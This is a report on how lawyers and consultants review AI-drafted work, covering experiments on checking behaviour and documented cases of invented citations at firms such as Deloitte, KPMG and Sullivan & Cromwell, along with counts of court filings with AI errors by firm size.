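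Full highlighting increased the time people took by 43 percent in the first task and 61 percent in the second. When only likely errors were highlighted, the increase was not statistically significant. Marking the statements that were probably right therefore seems to have slowed people down without helping them find more errors.

If the result holds elsewhere, highlighting would make checking worthwhile more often under any kind of fee. Suppose 10 percent of drafts contain a serious error and a check costs the firm $1,200. If the reviewer catches half the errors, the check pays for itself only when the average error would cost the firm at least $24,000. If highlighting raises the share caught to 60 percent, the threshold falls to $20,000.

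The gain would probably be smaller in practice. The tool was hypothetical, and people helped choose what it highlighted. A fully automatic tool would miss some errors and mark some sound statements as doubtful. The omissions were also easier to find than a missing precedent, because software could find them by comparing the prompt with the text. A precedent that nobody mentioned in the prompt would not appear in the blue note.

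Reviewers may also stop reading whatever the tool leaves unmarked. The researchers left some planted errors unhighlighted, which could have tested this, but MIT Sloan Management Review doesn't report separately how many of those errors people caught. It also doesn't say how many people took part. If the experiment was small, even a fairly large increase in time could have failed to reach statistical significance, so the claim of "little extra time" is less certain than it sounds.

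Two other results suggest that people need some help of this kind. Participants' final summaries were 60 to 80 percent identical to ChatGPT's text, although they were free to write their own. When the researchers asked afterwards whether participants had become more aware of the types of error to look for, the three groups gave nearly the same answers, so people who had missed more errors didn't seem to know it.

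### Pay, feedback and time limits

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested whether people accept fewer wrong AI answers when they have more reason to think. They used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though most people think of 10.

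In Shaw and Nave's experiments, participants could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and a wrong one to others. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, identifies the model as GPT-4o. The model's age matters less here than in the BCG experiment because the instructions determined whether its answers were right. In the first of three experiments, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI answers with minimal scrutiny.

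The third experiment, with 450 people recruited online, added money and feedback. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither the money nor the feedback.

| Measure | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the chatbot's answer when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
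| Followed the chatbot's answer when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was available but wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct when the chatbot was available and right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct on a puzzle without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people opened the chat. With a bonus and feedback, people became better at telling the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones. They rejected more of the wrong answers and slightly fewer of the right ones, but still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Even with the bonus and feedback, people who regularly used the chatbot got 40.6 percent of the puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, about the same as people with no chatbot, bonus or feedback.

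Shaw and Nave tested money and feedback only together, so their results don't show which of them worked. This matters to firms because one is easier to provide than the other. A firm can easily pay for accuracy, at least when it can tell afterwards whether the work was accurate. In the model by Huang and colleagues, paying people directly for checking also makes more of them check. Immediate feedback is harder to provide, since a lawyer may not learn of an error until the other side replies months later, and a consultant may never learn of it.

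Feedback probably explains much of this result. When participants followed the chatbot and were told their answer was incorrect, they saw that it was unreliable and had less reason to trust it on the next puzzle. A firm could imitate this by planting known errors in some drafts, telling reviewers straight after the review which ones they had missed, and removing the errors before delivery. This would take some review time, but the firm would also learn how good its reviewers are.

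Time pressure affected people differently than Shaw and Nave expected. In their second experiment, with 485 people, some had 30 seconds for each puzzle and others had no limit. Without the chatbot, the limit reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 percent. When the chatbot was wrong, regular users got 12.1 percent of puzzles right with the limit and 20.4 percent without it.

But people under the 30-second limit did not rely on the chatbot more. They consulted it on 49.9 percent of the puzzles, compared with 53.9 percent without the limit. When it was wrong, they followed it 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent without the limit. Their accuracy seems to have fallen mainly because they had less time to reason and because unfinished puzzles counted as wrong. Typing a question to the chatbot also takes up some of the 30 seconds.

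Huang and colleagues' model predicts that a tight deadline leads some people to hand over work unchecked. This experiment doesn't support that prediction, but it is weak evidence about time budgets in firms. Opening a chatbot took effort in the experiment, while a partner with nine drafts to release already has the AI's text on the screen and saves time by accepting it. People may also take different shortcuts when they have 30 seconds for a puzzle than when they have 40 minutes for a draft.

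Trust in AI better predicted who accepted wrong answers. People who trusted AI more were more likely to open the chat and, after opening it, to follow its advice. A firm that lets its most enthusiastic AI users check each other's drafts may therefore be choosing its least sceptical reviewers.

### Who drafted the document?

Firms increasingly describe AI systems as colleagues. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23 percent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. Wiles and colleagues then tested whether describing AI as a colleague changes how carefully managers check a draft.

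In January 2026, 857 of these managers returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. The human resources managers read job descriptions, and the finance managers read budget documents. The introduction attributed the same drafts to an AI tool the manager had used, to a human employee called Alex, or to an AI employee called ALEX-3. Alex and ALEX-3 supposedly reported to the manager and appeared on the department's chart.

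The main measure was the F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy: the share of the planted errors that the manager caught (recall), and the share of the manager's flags that were real errors (precision). The formula is

F1 = 2 × recall × precision ÷ (recall + precision)

A manager scores 1 for catching every error and flagging nothing else, and 0.5 if they catch half of the errors and half of their flags are correct.

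Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. In Wiles and colleagues' main version of this choice, managers who asked gained money if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost money otherwise. Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, their leaders and the AI system.

The label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main outcomes across the whole sample, but it did among managers whose own organisations listed AI agents on a chart.

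| Measure | All managers: AI tool | Effect of "AI employee" | Managers with AI on the chart: AI tool | Effect of "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| Asked for another review | 46% | +2.6 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility given to self | 59% | −1.7 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility given to the AI | 14% | +3.2 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

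For these managers, the F1 score fell by about 16 percent. The label "human employee" did not have the same effect, so describing the drafter as a subordinate doesn't explain the drop. Wiles and colleagues suggest that where AI already has a formal position, managers come to see the draft as someone else's responsibility. But an AI system can't bear that responsibility, because it can't be disciplined for an error.

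The subgroup result needs to be repeated before a firm relies on it. If 23 percent of the final sample worked in such organisations, the subgroup had about 187 people, or about 62 for each label. Researchers who test enough subgroups will find an effect in one by chance. Bedard (2026), in *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, registered the trial before it began and listed error detection and requests for review among its main outcomes. The public part of the registration doesn't mention organisational charts, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The result is more credible because the effects on accuracy, requests and responsibility fit one explanation, and because Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by AI use, industry or company size.

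*Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, BCG's public summary of Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), overstates the evidence. It reports that participants found 18 percent fewer errors when AI was "framed as an employee", but doesn't mention that the framing had no significant effect on the average manager.

Even in the subgroup, the employee label might not let more errors through, because managers who saw it checked less carefully but also asked for more help. Suppose, using the F1 scores as a rough guide, that managers catch 44 percent of errors under the tool label and 37 percent under the employee label, and that a second reviewer catches half of the rest. If managers request a second review for 50 percent of documents under the tool label and 72 percent under the employee label, about 42 and 40 of every 100 errors would get through, respectively. The firm would pay for 22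 more second reviews per 100 documents under the employee label and still miss about as many errors.

When a second review was free, 98 percent of managers under the tool label wanted one. When it could cost them money, only 45 percent did. The paid version also rewarded managers for asking when they had done badly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price. But it suggests that juniors will ask for a second reader far less often in firms where they lose face or billable time by asking.

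### Fees and the number of drafts

Of the methods a firm could try to improve checking, highlighting likely errors has the most encouraging evidence from realistic work. Bonuses with immediate feedback had a large effect, but on puzzles that take about a minute. Naming a person as responsible for each draft costs a firm little and is sensible for legal reasons, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

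None of these experiments compared hourly pay with a fixed fee or varied the number of drafts per reviewer. The closest to a fee comparison is the bonus in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which resembles a success-based fee because people earned it only for correct answers. In the AI-employee trial, all the managers had the same five documents and 20 minutes to review them, so the trial can't show whether a different number of documents would have changed the results.

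One trial could test the effects of both workload and payment method. Researchers could give lawyers six hours to review AI drafts with planted errors, randomly assigning three drafts to half of the lawyers and nine to the other half. Within each half, some would earn an hourly rate for time spent reviewing and others a fixed sum per draft, with the freedom to stop early. If each lawyer faced one planted error and half of them normally caught it, about 390 people in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall of ten percentage points. That is close to the size of the AI-employee trial. Planting several errors per person would reduce the number of people needed.

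The results of such a trial would apply better to lawyers who work alone than to large firms, where the client's fee affects salaried associates only through targets, deadlines and what partners ask for. To measure these indirect effects, researchers would have to randomise the fee or the time budget across whole projects inside a firm, and few partners are likely to allow that.

An experiment that lasts a few hours would also miss the effect of routine. Every document in the AI-employee trial contained errors, and Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong often enough for people to notice. A reviewer at a firm with a good AI system might read dozens of sound drafts before seeing a bad one. By then the reviewer may be bored, and some British accountants gave boredom as a reason for skipping audit tests. Experiments in which errors are common may therefore make people look more alert than they would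 be at work.

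## Documented failures at consulting and law firms

Since 2025, several large firms have sent out work citing sources that AI seems to have invented. Letters, court papers and press reports show part of what went wrong. In each case, someone outside the firm found the errors, sometimes months later. In their public explanations, the firms seldom say who wrote the faulty passages, and they don't say how many hours anyone spent on review.

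### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the rules and software behind its penalties for jobseekers who miss their obligations. CFO Dive puts the contract at about A$440,000. The department paid in instalments, and the last one depended on a final report that met professional standards. That resembles a fixed fee, but clients can also pay capped hourly fees in instalments, so the type of fee is uncertain.

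The department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI on the department's own servers to analyse computer code. In a letter of September 2025, which the Department of Finance later released, Deloitte disclosed that its staff had also used ChatGPT and an in-house tool called MyAssist for two jobs at the end of the project. They asked the AI to shorten a summary of a court case. They also gave it the list of sources and the draft citations, and asked it to complete and format the citations.

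The final report, dated 4 July 2025, credited the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford with two books she never wrote. It also contained an invented quotation from a judge. In emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist pointed out that the court order contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with the numbers Deloitte gave. In three places, the report gave the case reference of an unrelated migration case.

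Deloitte's account explains a wrong page number more easily than a non-existent book. Formatting a list of real sources doesn't require adding new ones. Perhaps the draft citations were so incomplete that the AI filled the gaps with plausible titles, or perhaps the list already contained invented works, which would mean someone had also used AI for research.

Deloitte's own team should have caught the errors. Their training stressed reviewing all AI output against the sources, and according to the September letter, they had reviewed the output and corrected some mistakes but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte's Australian chief executive apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements could be true if somebody looked over the citations but skipped a required step. Neither gives the hours spent on review or the reviewer's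 rank.

The client also looked at the footnotes, and three days before delivery an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers. Testing links is a poor way to find invented books, because citations to printed books often have no link.

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors soon after publication. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, he told reporters he knew at once that one of the Crawford books was either an AI invention or "the world's best kept secret". A reader from another field would probably not have questioned the footnote.

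The emails include a source-by-source check done after publication. One of its two lists has 45 entries for the first 44 footnotes, and 13 of those entries are marked for review. Some had small faults, such as a wrong date or two authors' first names swapped. The checker could not find four of the sources. Human writers make the smaller mistakes too, so the 13 entries are not a count of AI errors.

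Looking up every source would have cost Deloitte far less than the refund did. The final report had at least 138 footnotes. At ten minutes each and an assumed A$300 an hour, checking them would have taken 23 hours and cost A$6,900. The department reclaimed the last instalment of A$97,587, about 22 percent of the price. If checking would have prevented the refund, it was worth doing as long as the risk of such a refund was above about 7 percent. Deloitte might have put the risk lower in July 2025, before any scandal of this kind, but this calculation also leaves out the damage to its reputation.

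Accounting Times' *Partner responsible for Deloitte AI bungle reportedly leaving the firm* (2025) relays a newspaper report that the Deloitte partner in charge was retiring from the partnership. By December, finance officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on the government's list of approved suppliers and asking other departments about its work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

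Deloitte had also broken its own policy by not telling the client about the extra AI use. It then told finance officials that the client knew AI had caused the errors. The client denied this, and HRD's *Deloitte partner responsible for the AI debacle to leave the company* reports that Deloitte withdrew the claim. Disclosure matters for checking because a client who knows that AI completed the footnotes has a reason to look for invented sources as well as broken links.

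Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings. That is probably true if staff reached the findings before they used AI on the citations, but in that case the invented sources never supported the findings. Rudge objected that Deloitte had replaced false references with several new ones without clearly showing that its original claims had rested on evidence. Confirming only that each source exists would not answer this objection.

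### Deloitte's report for Newfoundland and Labrador

Deloitte's Canadian firm made a similar mistake on a larger project. In May 2025, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador published Deloitte's 526-page plan for staffing its health service. The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* reported in November that at least four of the cited papers did not exist or appeared not to. One was a study of whether a programme to keep nurses in rural areas was worth its cost. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor named as a co-author in Deloitte's citation, told the site that her team had never done such a study or had the financial data for one.

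The province paid C$1,598,485 between March 2023 and March 2025, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI errors*. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, reports that it paid in eight instalments. As in Australia, these details do not show whether the price depended on hours. The 2023 contract had no terms about AI.

In The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*, a Deloitte spokesperson accepted full responsibility for the citations. The spokesperson said that the firm had not used AI to write the report, only "to support a small number of research citations", and that the recommendations stood. The statement doesn't identify who added the citations or whether anyone looked them up. But it suggests a different failure from the one in Australia, where staff apparently used AI to tidy up references. Here, "support"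 could mean asking AI to find evidence for a claim someone had already written.

A quick sample of the references might have missed these errors. If the report had 400 citations and four were invented, a reviewer who looked up 20 at random would have had only a 19 percent chance of finding at least one of the four. To be confident of catching them all, the reviewer would have had to look up nearly every citation, which would take about 67 hours at ten minutes each. That work would have cost only a small part of C$1.6 million.

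The financial cost to Deloitte is unclear. The province had made its last payment eight months before the errors came to light, so it had nothing left to withhold. In March 2026, the province was still "reviewing options related to compensation" (The Canadian Press, *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI*, 2026). The province's professional body for accountants was investigating the firm at the time. In August, a watchdog said it could not investigate (Brake, *Watchdog says it can’t investigate Deloitte over use of AI*, 2026). Brake also reports that Deloitte helped shape the government's response to the original story, according to internal emails. A client that has published a faulty report may share the firm's interest in playing down the errors.

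Deloitte also kept other government work. paNOW's *Feds defend $1.1-million Deloitte contract for AI advice after firm admitted mistakes* (2025) describes a federal contract, worth up to C$1.1 million, for advice on using AI. The department awarded the contract before Deloitte admitted the errors, and it defended the contract afterwards. One retained contract can't show how much business the firm lost.

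A third Deloitte report may not belong with the other two, because AI's role in it has not yet been confirmed. In September 2026, the mayor of Wellington, New Zealand, said that AI had written much of a NZ$435,000 report on the city council's staffing. RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026) reports that Deloitte had found 330 excess staff, but had counted some employees twice by including vacant roles. People made this kind of mistake long before generative AI, and a reviewer who checked only the references would not have caught it.

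### Reports that firms give away

Consulting firms also publish free reports to attract clients. The firms pay the full cost of these reports, with no client waiting to read them or able to ask for a refund. Between May and July 2026, errors came to light in free reports from three of the largest firms, EY, KPMG and PwC.

KPMG's case is the best documented. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, examined the report's 45 citations and concluded that only five pointed accurately to real sources. According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, about half of the factual claims that relied on those citations also appeared to be false or misattributed. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway as evidence of AI agents, several years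 before such agents were in general use.

GPTZero gains publicity from finding errors like these, so its counts need some independent support. The Financial Times verified the errors in KPMG's report. Organisations described in the report, including the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London, disputed what it said about them, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report*. The count of 40 bad citations still needs careful interpretation, because most were loose paraphrases of real sources, often with missing links or the wrong author, and only some had no matching original.

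Even so, it is very unlikely that anyone at KPMG checked the citations against their sources. By GPTZero's count, a reader who checked two of the 45 citations at random would have had a 99 percent chance of finding a faulty one. KPMG removed the report and began a review. It said it expects its staff to have a person validate content and verify sources. It has not said who wrote or approved the report.

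City AM also reports that in May 2026 EY withdrew a loyalty programme study that contained fake footnotes and apparent AI hallucinations. GPTZero's chief executive said that EY acted after his company's investigation. The size and cause of the problem are less clear than in KPMG's case, and the withdrawal alone doesn't establish that AI wrote the study.

The evidence on PwC's Middle East firm is weaker still. OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and its summary is AI-generated. According to the entry, GPTZero found fabricated citations and claims that nobody could verify in four PwC reports from 2024 to 2026. If this is right, PwC repeated the error over about two years, and a single lapse would be unlikely to explain it. But independent confirmation matters more here than in KPMG's case, because GPTZero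 is the only source of the finding.

No client had paid for these reports, so the firms had no fees to refund. They did lose the use of reports they had paid to produce, and some credibility with potential clients. The false claims were especially awkward for KPMG because its report promoted AI. They may also harm other people. According to City AM, trade publications and a Czech newspaper repeated KPMG's false claims, and AI chatbots have cited them.

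### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

Bloomberg Law's *Top Law Firm Apologizes to Bankruptcy Judge for AI Hallucination* (2026) describes an emergency motion that the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed on 9 April 2026 in the bankruptcy of Prince Global Holdings. The opposing lawyers, from Boies Schiller Flexner, found false citations and misquotations of the bankruptcy code in the motion. Sullivan & Cromwell, which had rules against such errors, apologised to the judge on 18 April.

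The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports 42 inaccuracies. ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports around three dozen, some of which the firm attributed to clerical mistakes. The totals may differ because one citation can contain several errors.

Andrew Dietderich, co-head of the restructuring group, wrote the apology. According to Legal IT Insider, he wrote that the firm gives lawyers access to AI tools only after they complete two training modules, and that it tracks completion. Whoever used AI on the motion broke the firm's policy. A separate review of legal citations then missed both the AI errors and the clerical ones.

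The number of errors suggests that this second review was very limited. A review that catches nine errors in ten would leave about 40 only if the draft had started with about 400. Much more likely, the reviewer never compared most of the citations with their sources, or nobody completed the review. Dietderich does not say in the letter which of these happened, or name the AI tool.

The reason for the failure is hard to judge without knowing how the work was divided. An emergency motion leaves little time, but the firm has not disclosed how many people worked on it or how long they had. The fee is also unknown. The firm apologised, rechecked its other filings in the case and found no more AI errors. Clients are unlikely to have paid for the recheck, so the firm probably lost some billable time in addition to the embarrassment.

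Gordon Rees, a large American law firm, apologised in October 2025 for invented citations in a hospital's bankruptcy case in Alabama, and agreed to pay more than $55,000 towards other parties' legal costs. City AM reports that a High Court judge in Britain criticised the law firm Pinsent Masons after one of its lawyers submitted AI-generated letters with false legal information. There is no public information on how these firms charged for the work or how long anyone spent reviewing it.

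### Drafts that pass between firms

When two firms share a case, each may think the other has checked the draft. Ellis George and K&L Gates jointly represented a client suing the insurer State Farm in California. A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who put the material into the brief without knowing that AI had been used. In May 2025, Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, found that about nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong and that at least two of the authorities did not exist. Nobody at either firm seems to have checked the citations before filing.

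Wilner ordered the two firms to pay a total of about $31,000 and did not fine the individual lawyers. He had noticed the problem himself when he tried to look up some of the authorities. When he asked about two of them, the lawyers filed a corrected version that still contained AI errors. His question had given them a strong reason to check everything, so lack of incentive seems a poor explanation for the second failure. They may have assumed that the two citations he asked about were the only bad ones.

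Sharing a draft between two firms can make checking less likely. Suppose each firm checks 90 percent of its drafts when it works alone, but only half when it expects the other firm to check. If they decide independently, nobody checks 25 percent of shared drafts, compared with 10 percent of drafts by a single firm. The firms can avoid this by agreeing which of them will check each draft.

American courts often require lawyers from another state to work with a local lawyer, known as local counsel, who knows the court's rules and may file documents for them. In a Delaware case reported in November 2026, the local counsel said he had received a brief containing AI citation errors at the last minute, but he took responsibility for the errors anyway. The judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had broken the rules of professional conduct, but spared the local counsel and imposed $3,000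 sanctions on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

Not fining the local lawyer gives others in his position less reason to insist on seeing drafts earlier or to refuse to sign late ones. The effect may be small, because a public finding of misconduct can hurt a lawyer more than a $3,000 fine. Sparing him may also seem fair, since he had little time and did not try to blame the others.

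### Does the business model explain the failures?

The table compares the cases with the main explanations based on how firms charge and organise their work.

| Case | Fixed fee | Urgent | No paying client | Shared between firms | Firm admits that staff broke its rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Possible | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland | Possible | No sign | No | No | No |
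| KPMG, EY and PwC | No fee | No sign | Yes | No | No |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Unknown | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Gordon Rees | Unknown | Unknown | No | No | Unknown |
| Ellis George and K&L Gates | Unknown | Unknown | No | Yes | Unknown |
| Delaware brief | Unknown | For local counsel | No | Yes | Unknown |

A fixed fee could explain the errors in the two Deloitte reports, because the firm would then have paid for any extra checking itself. But in Deloitte's account, its staff used AI for only a small part of each job. If formatting the Australian citations by hand would have taken three eight-hour days at A$300 an hour, AI would have saved A$7,200, or less than 2 percent of the contract. A firm trying to cut costs would have saved much more by using AI for research and drafting.

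Boredom, which some British accountants blamed for skipped audit tests, seems at least as plausible. A junior tired of formatting footnotes might have used ChatGPT under any type of fee. The fee is more likely to have affected how carefully somebody then reviewed the result.

Urgency could explain the failures involving the Sullivan & Cromwell motion and the Delaware local counsel. It explains the Australian report less well, because that project lasted six months. The client did plan to send its last comments on a Wednesday and receive the final version that Friday, which left Deloitte a day or two for corrections. Urgency also explains the Newfoundland case less well, since payments there covered two years. Even where time was short, the business model may not have been the reason, because courts and clients set deadlines under every type of fee. Staffing matters more directly because it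 determines whether a second lawyer is free to read an urgent draft.

Sullivan & Cromwell's failure suggests that hourly billing is not enough to ensure checking. Large American firms mostly charge by the hour, so the firm could probably have billed the client for looking up the citations. If it did charge by the hour, it neglected a check that a client would pay for. Hourly firms might still fail less often than others, so this case does not show that hourly billing has no effect.

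The free reports fit the theory best. Checking them brings in no fee, and a consultant with a target for paid hours has a reason to finish quickly. Yet the reports carried the firm's name and described well-known companies that could easily spot a false claim. Looking up KPMG's 45 citations at ten minutes each would have taken less than a day. The firm had good reason to want this done, even if the person preparing the report had little reason to do it. This resembles the model by Huang and colleagues, in which an employee skips a check that the employer would want.

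Individual carelessness or ignorance could explain any of the cases. Ebrahim Bagheri, an academic whom Canadian HR Reporter interviewed about Deloitte for *AI vendors and consultants*, thinks that one or a few people on the project used AI without the firm as a whole knowing, and that the firm did not know the citations were false. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation at Deloitte's Australian firm and Sullivan & Cromwell, where staff had received training on AI, though people can complete such training and still not expect errors in the next draft.

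Firms have an interest in blaming individuals, because a client may forgive one careless employee more readily than a bad system. Their explanations can still be true. Individual carelessness and a bad system can also both contribute to a failure, since a careless person is more likely to get a false citation past a reviewer who has too many drafts to read. Separating the two causes would require knowing whether a typical colleague with the same deadline and budget would have done the check.

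One case from outside the professions suggests that this kind of failure can happen without commercial fees. In 2025, Newfoundland and Labrador also published a ten-year education plan with false citations. Its two authors said the errors had probably arisen inside the government after they submitted their draft, and the education department seemed to confirm this when it called the AI-generated citations unacceptable, according to The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed*. Civil servants don't bill clients or share a partnership's profits, but they do have deadlines and superiors with limited time to read, so workload could still be a common cause.

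### Why failures alone can't show a cause

Everyone who studies these cases starts with a failure and looks back for a reason. They nearly always find one, because most professional work has a deadline, a limited budget or more than one author. To learn whether any of these causes failures, they also need to know how common it is in work that went well.

Suppose a consulting firm does 800 projects for a fixed fee and 200 by the hour, and sends out invented sources in 1 percent of each group. It will have eight fixed-fee failures and two hourly ones. Someone who looked only at those ten failures would find that 80 percent had a fixed fee and might blame the fee, although it made no difference.

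Which failures become known also depends on who examines the reports. All three paid Deloitte reports were for public bodies, which often publish what they buy. Suppose firms write 1,000 reports for governments and 1,000 confidential ones for companies, and 20 reports in each group have invented sources. If outsiders discover half of the bad government reports but only one in twenty of the confidential ones, the public will hear of ten government failures and one private failure. Government work will then look ten times as risky, even though the risk is the same.

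The time it took to find the errors suggests that such differences are real. Sullivan & Cromwell apologised nine days after filing, because its opponents had a strong reason to look up its citations. An expert academic exposed the errors in Deloitte's Australian report within about seven weeks. The Newfoundland report was public for six months before journalists found the errors, and KPMG's for about eight. A similar report in a company's private files might never reach a reader who knows the field and has a reason to complain.

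Three of the consulting cases involve Deloitte, but this is only weak evidence that Deloitte checks its work less carefully than its rivals. After the Australian scandal, journalists had more reason to examine other Deloitte reports, and GPTZero gets more publicity from a famous firm than from an obscure one. Deloitte is also one of the largest firms, so it would have more failures than most even if its error rate were average.

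Outsiders mostly report invented sources, which are easy to confirm, so the public record contains little information about errors of omission or wrong conclusions.

The Sullivan & Cromwell case shows that written rules, compulsory training and a second review do not guarantee that someone will check a draft. The State Farm brief shows that two established firms can both leave a draft unchecked. Neither case shows how often drafts go unchecked, or whether the same firms would have had more failures without their safeguards.

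The firms hold much better evidence than they have published. Time sheets record how many hours each person charged to a project, and document systems often log who opened a draft and when. A firm could match each failed project with three similar ones from the same month that a full check had shown to be sound, then compare their fees, deadlines and hours of review. If most of the failed projects had used up their review budget and few of the sound ones had, workload would be a much more convincing explanation. A single firm would have too few known failures for a reliable comparison, so several would have to pool their records. They have little reason to do so while clients are asking for refunds.

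## Court cases with AI errors counted by size of firm

Judges discuss bad filings in public decisions, so the record of AI errors is much larger for the courts than for consulting. There are now enough of these decisions to compare firms of different sizes. If a staffing pyramid leaves partners too little time to check drafts, large firms with many associates should appear in them more often than lawyers who work alone.

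### Charlotin's database

Most of the counts come from one list. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started it in April 2025 because he could find little data on hallucinations in legal work. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals and targeted searches, and software extracts and tags the details.

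Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes cases in which a court or tribunal discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference and found or implied that someone relied on invented material. That material is usually a fake case, but it can also be a false quotation or a real case that doesn't support the argument. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved. He leaves out fake citations that no court has linked to AI.

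An entry on the list doesn't have to involve a punishment. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list on 12 October 2026 and found 587 American entries involving a lawyer, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. The number of lawyer entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the download date.

The number of cases per quarter may have stopped rising. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. But Charlotin finds many decisions late. Robert's figures leave 944 cases from before 2026, while Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 at the end of December, so Charlotin must have added about 230 older decisions since then. If late additions raise the third-quarter figure by 25%,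 it will exceed the current first-quarter figure.

Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found no steady improvement in ChatGPT's citations up to late 2025. They gave eight generations of ChatGPT the same 92 drafting tasks and looked up more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25 percent with early models to 1.2 percent with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6 percent with GPT-5.1. Models released since then may well do better.

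The remaining errors may also be harder to see. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. A brief with these faults cites real cases and looks like ordinary legal writing, so a judge may never mention AI.

Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that the list includes only people who got caught and whose court reported it. Both points are fair because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write.

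### Lawyers and people without one

Most American entries concern people who represented themselves. They have no partners, juniors or fees, so their cases provide no evidence about how professional firms work. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren’t as Bad as You Think* separated these cases from lawyers' cases in early March 2026, and Vaquill did so again in October.

| American entries | Lawyers | Self-represented people | Lawyers' share of the two |
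|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 114 | 160 | 42% |
| March 2026 | 257 | 412 | 38% |
| October 2026 | 587 | 885 | 40% |

The number of cases involving lawyers therefore grew about fivefold in a year, while their share barely changed. More people are also suing without a lawyer. Bloomberg Law's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* reports that one law firm counted a 49 percent rise in employment lawsuits of this kind in one year.

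### Pfefferkorn's count by firm size

The October 2025 row comes from *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* by Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, who used American court orders from June 2023 to 7 October 2025. She removed one duplicate and two cases that actually involved self-represented people, leaving 114. She then looked up each lawyer's firm and took its size from its website or a directory. Sometimes she had to guess that a lawyer worked alone, for example when the lawyer had no website and the practice bore only the lawyer's name.

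Some cases involved several firms. She counted each of them unless the court blamed only one, which gave 129 firms or offices.

| Lawyers in the firm | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One (solo practice) | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2–25 | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26–100 | 4 | 3.1% |
| 101–200 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 201–500 | 3 | 2.3% |
| 501–700 | 1 | 0.8% |
| 701–1,000 | 0 | 0% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 1.6% |
| Government offices | 2 | 1.6% |

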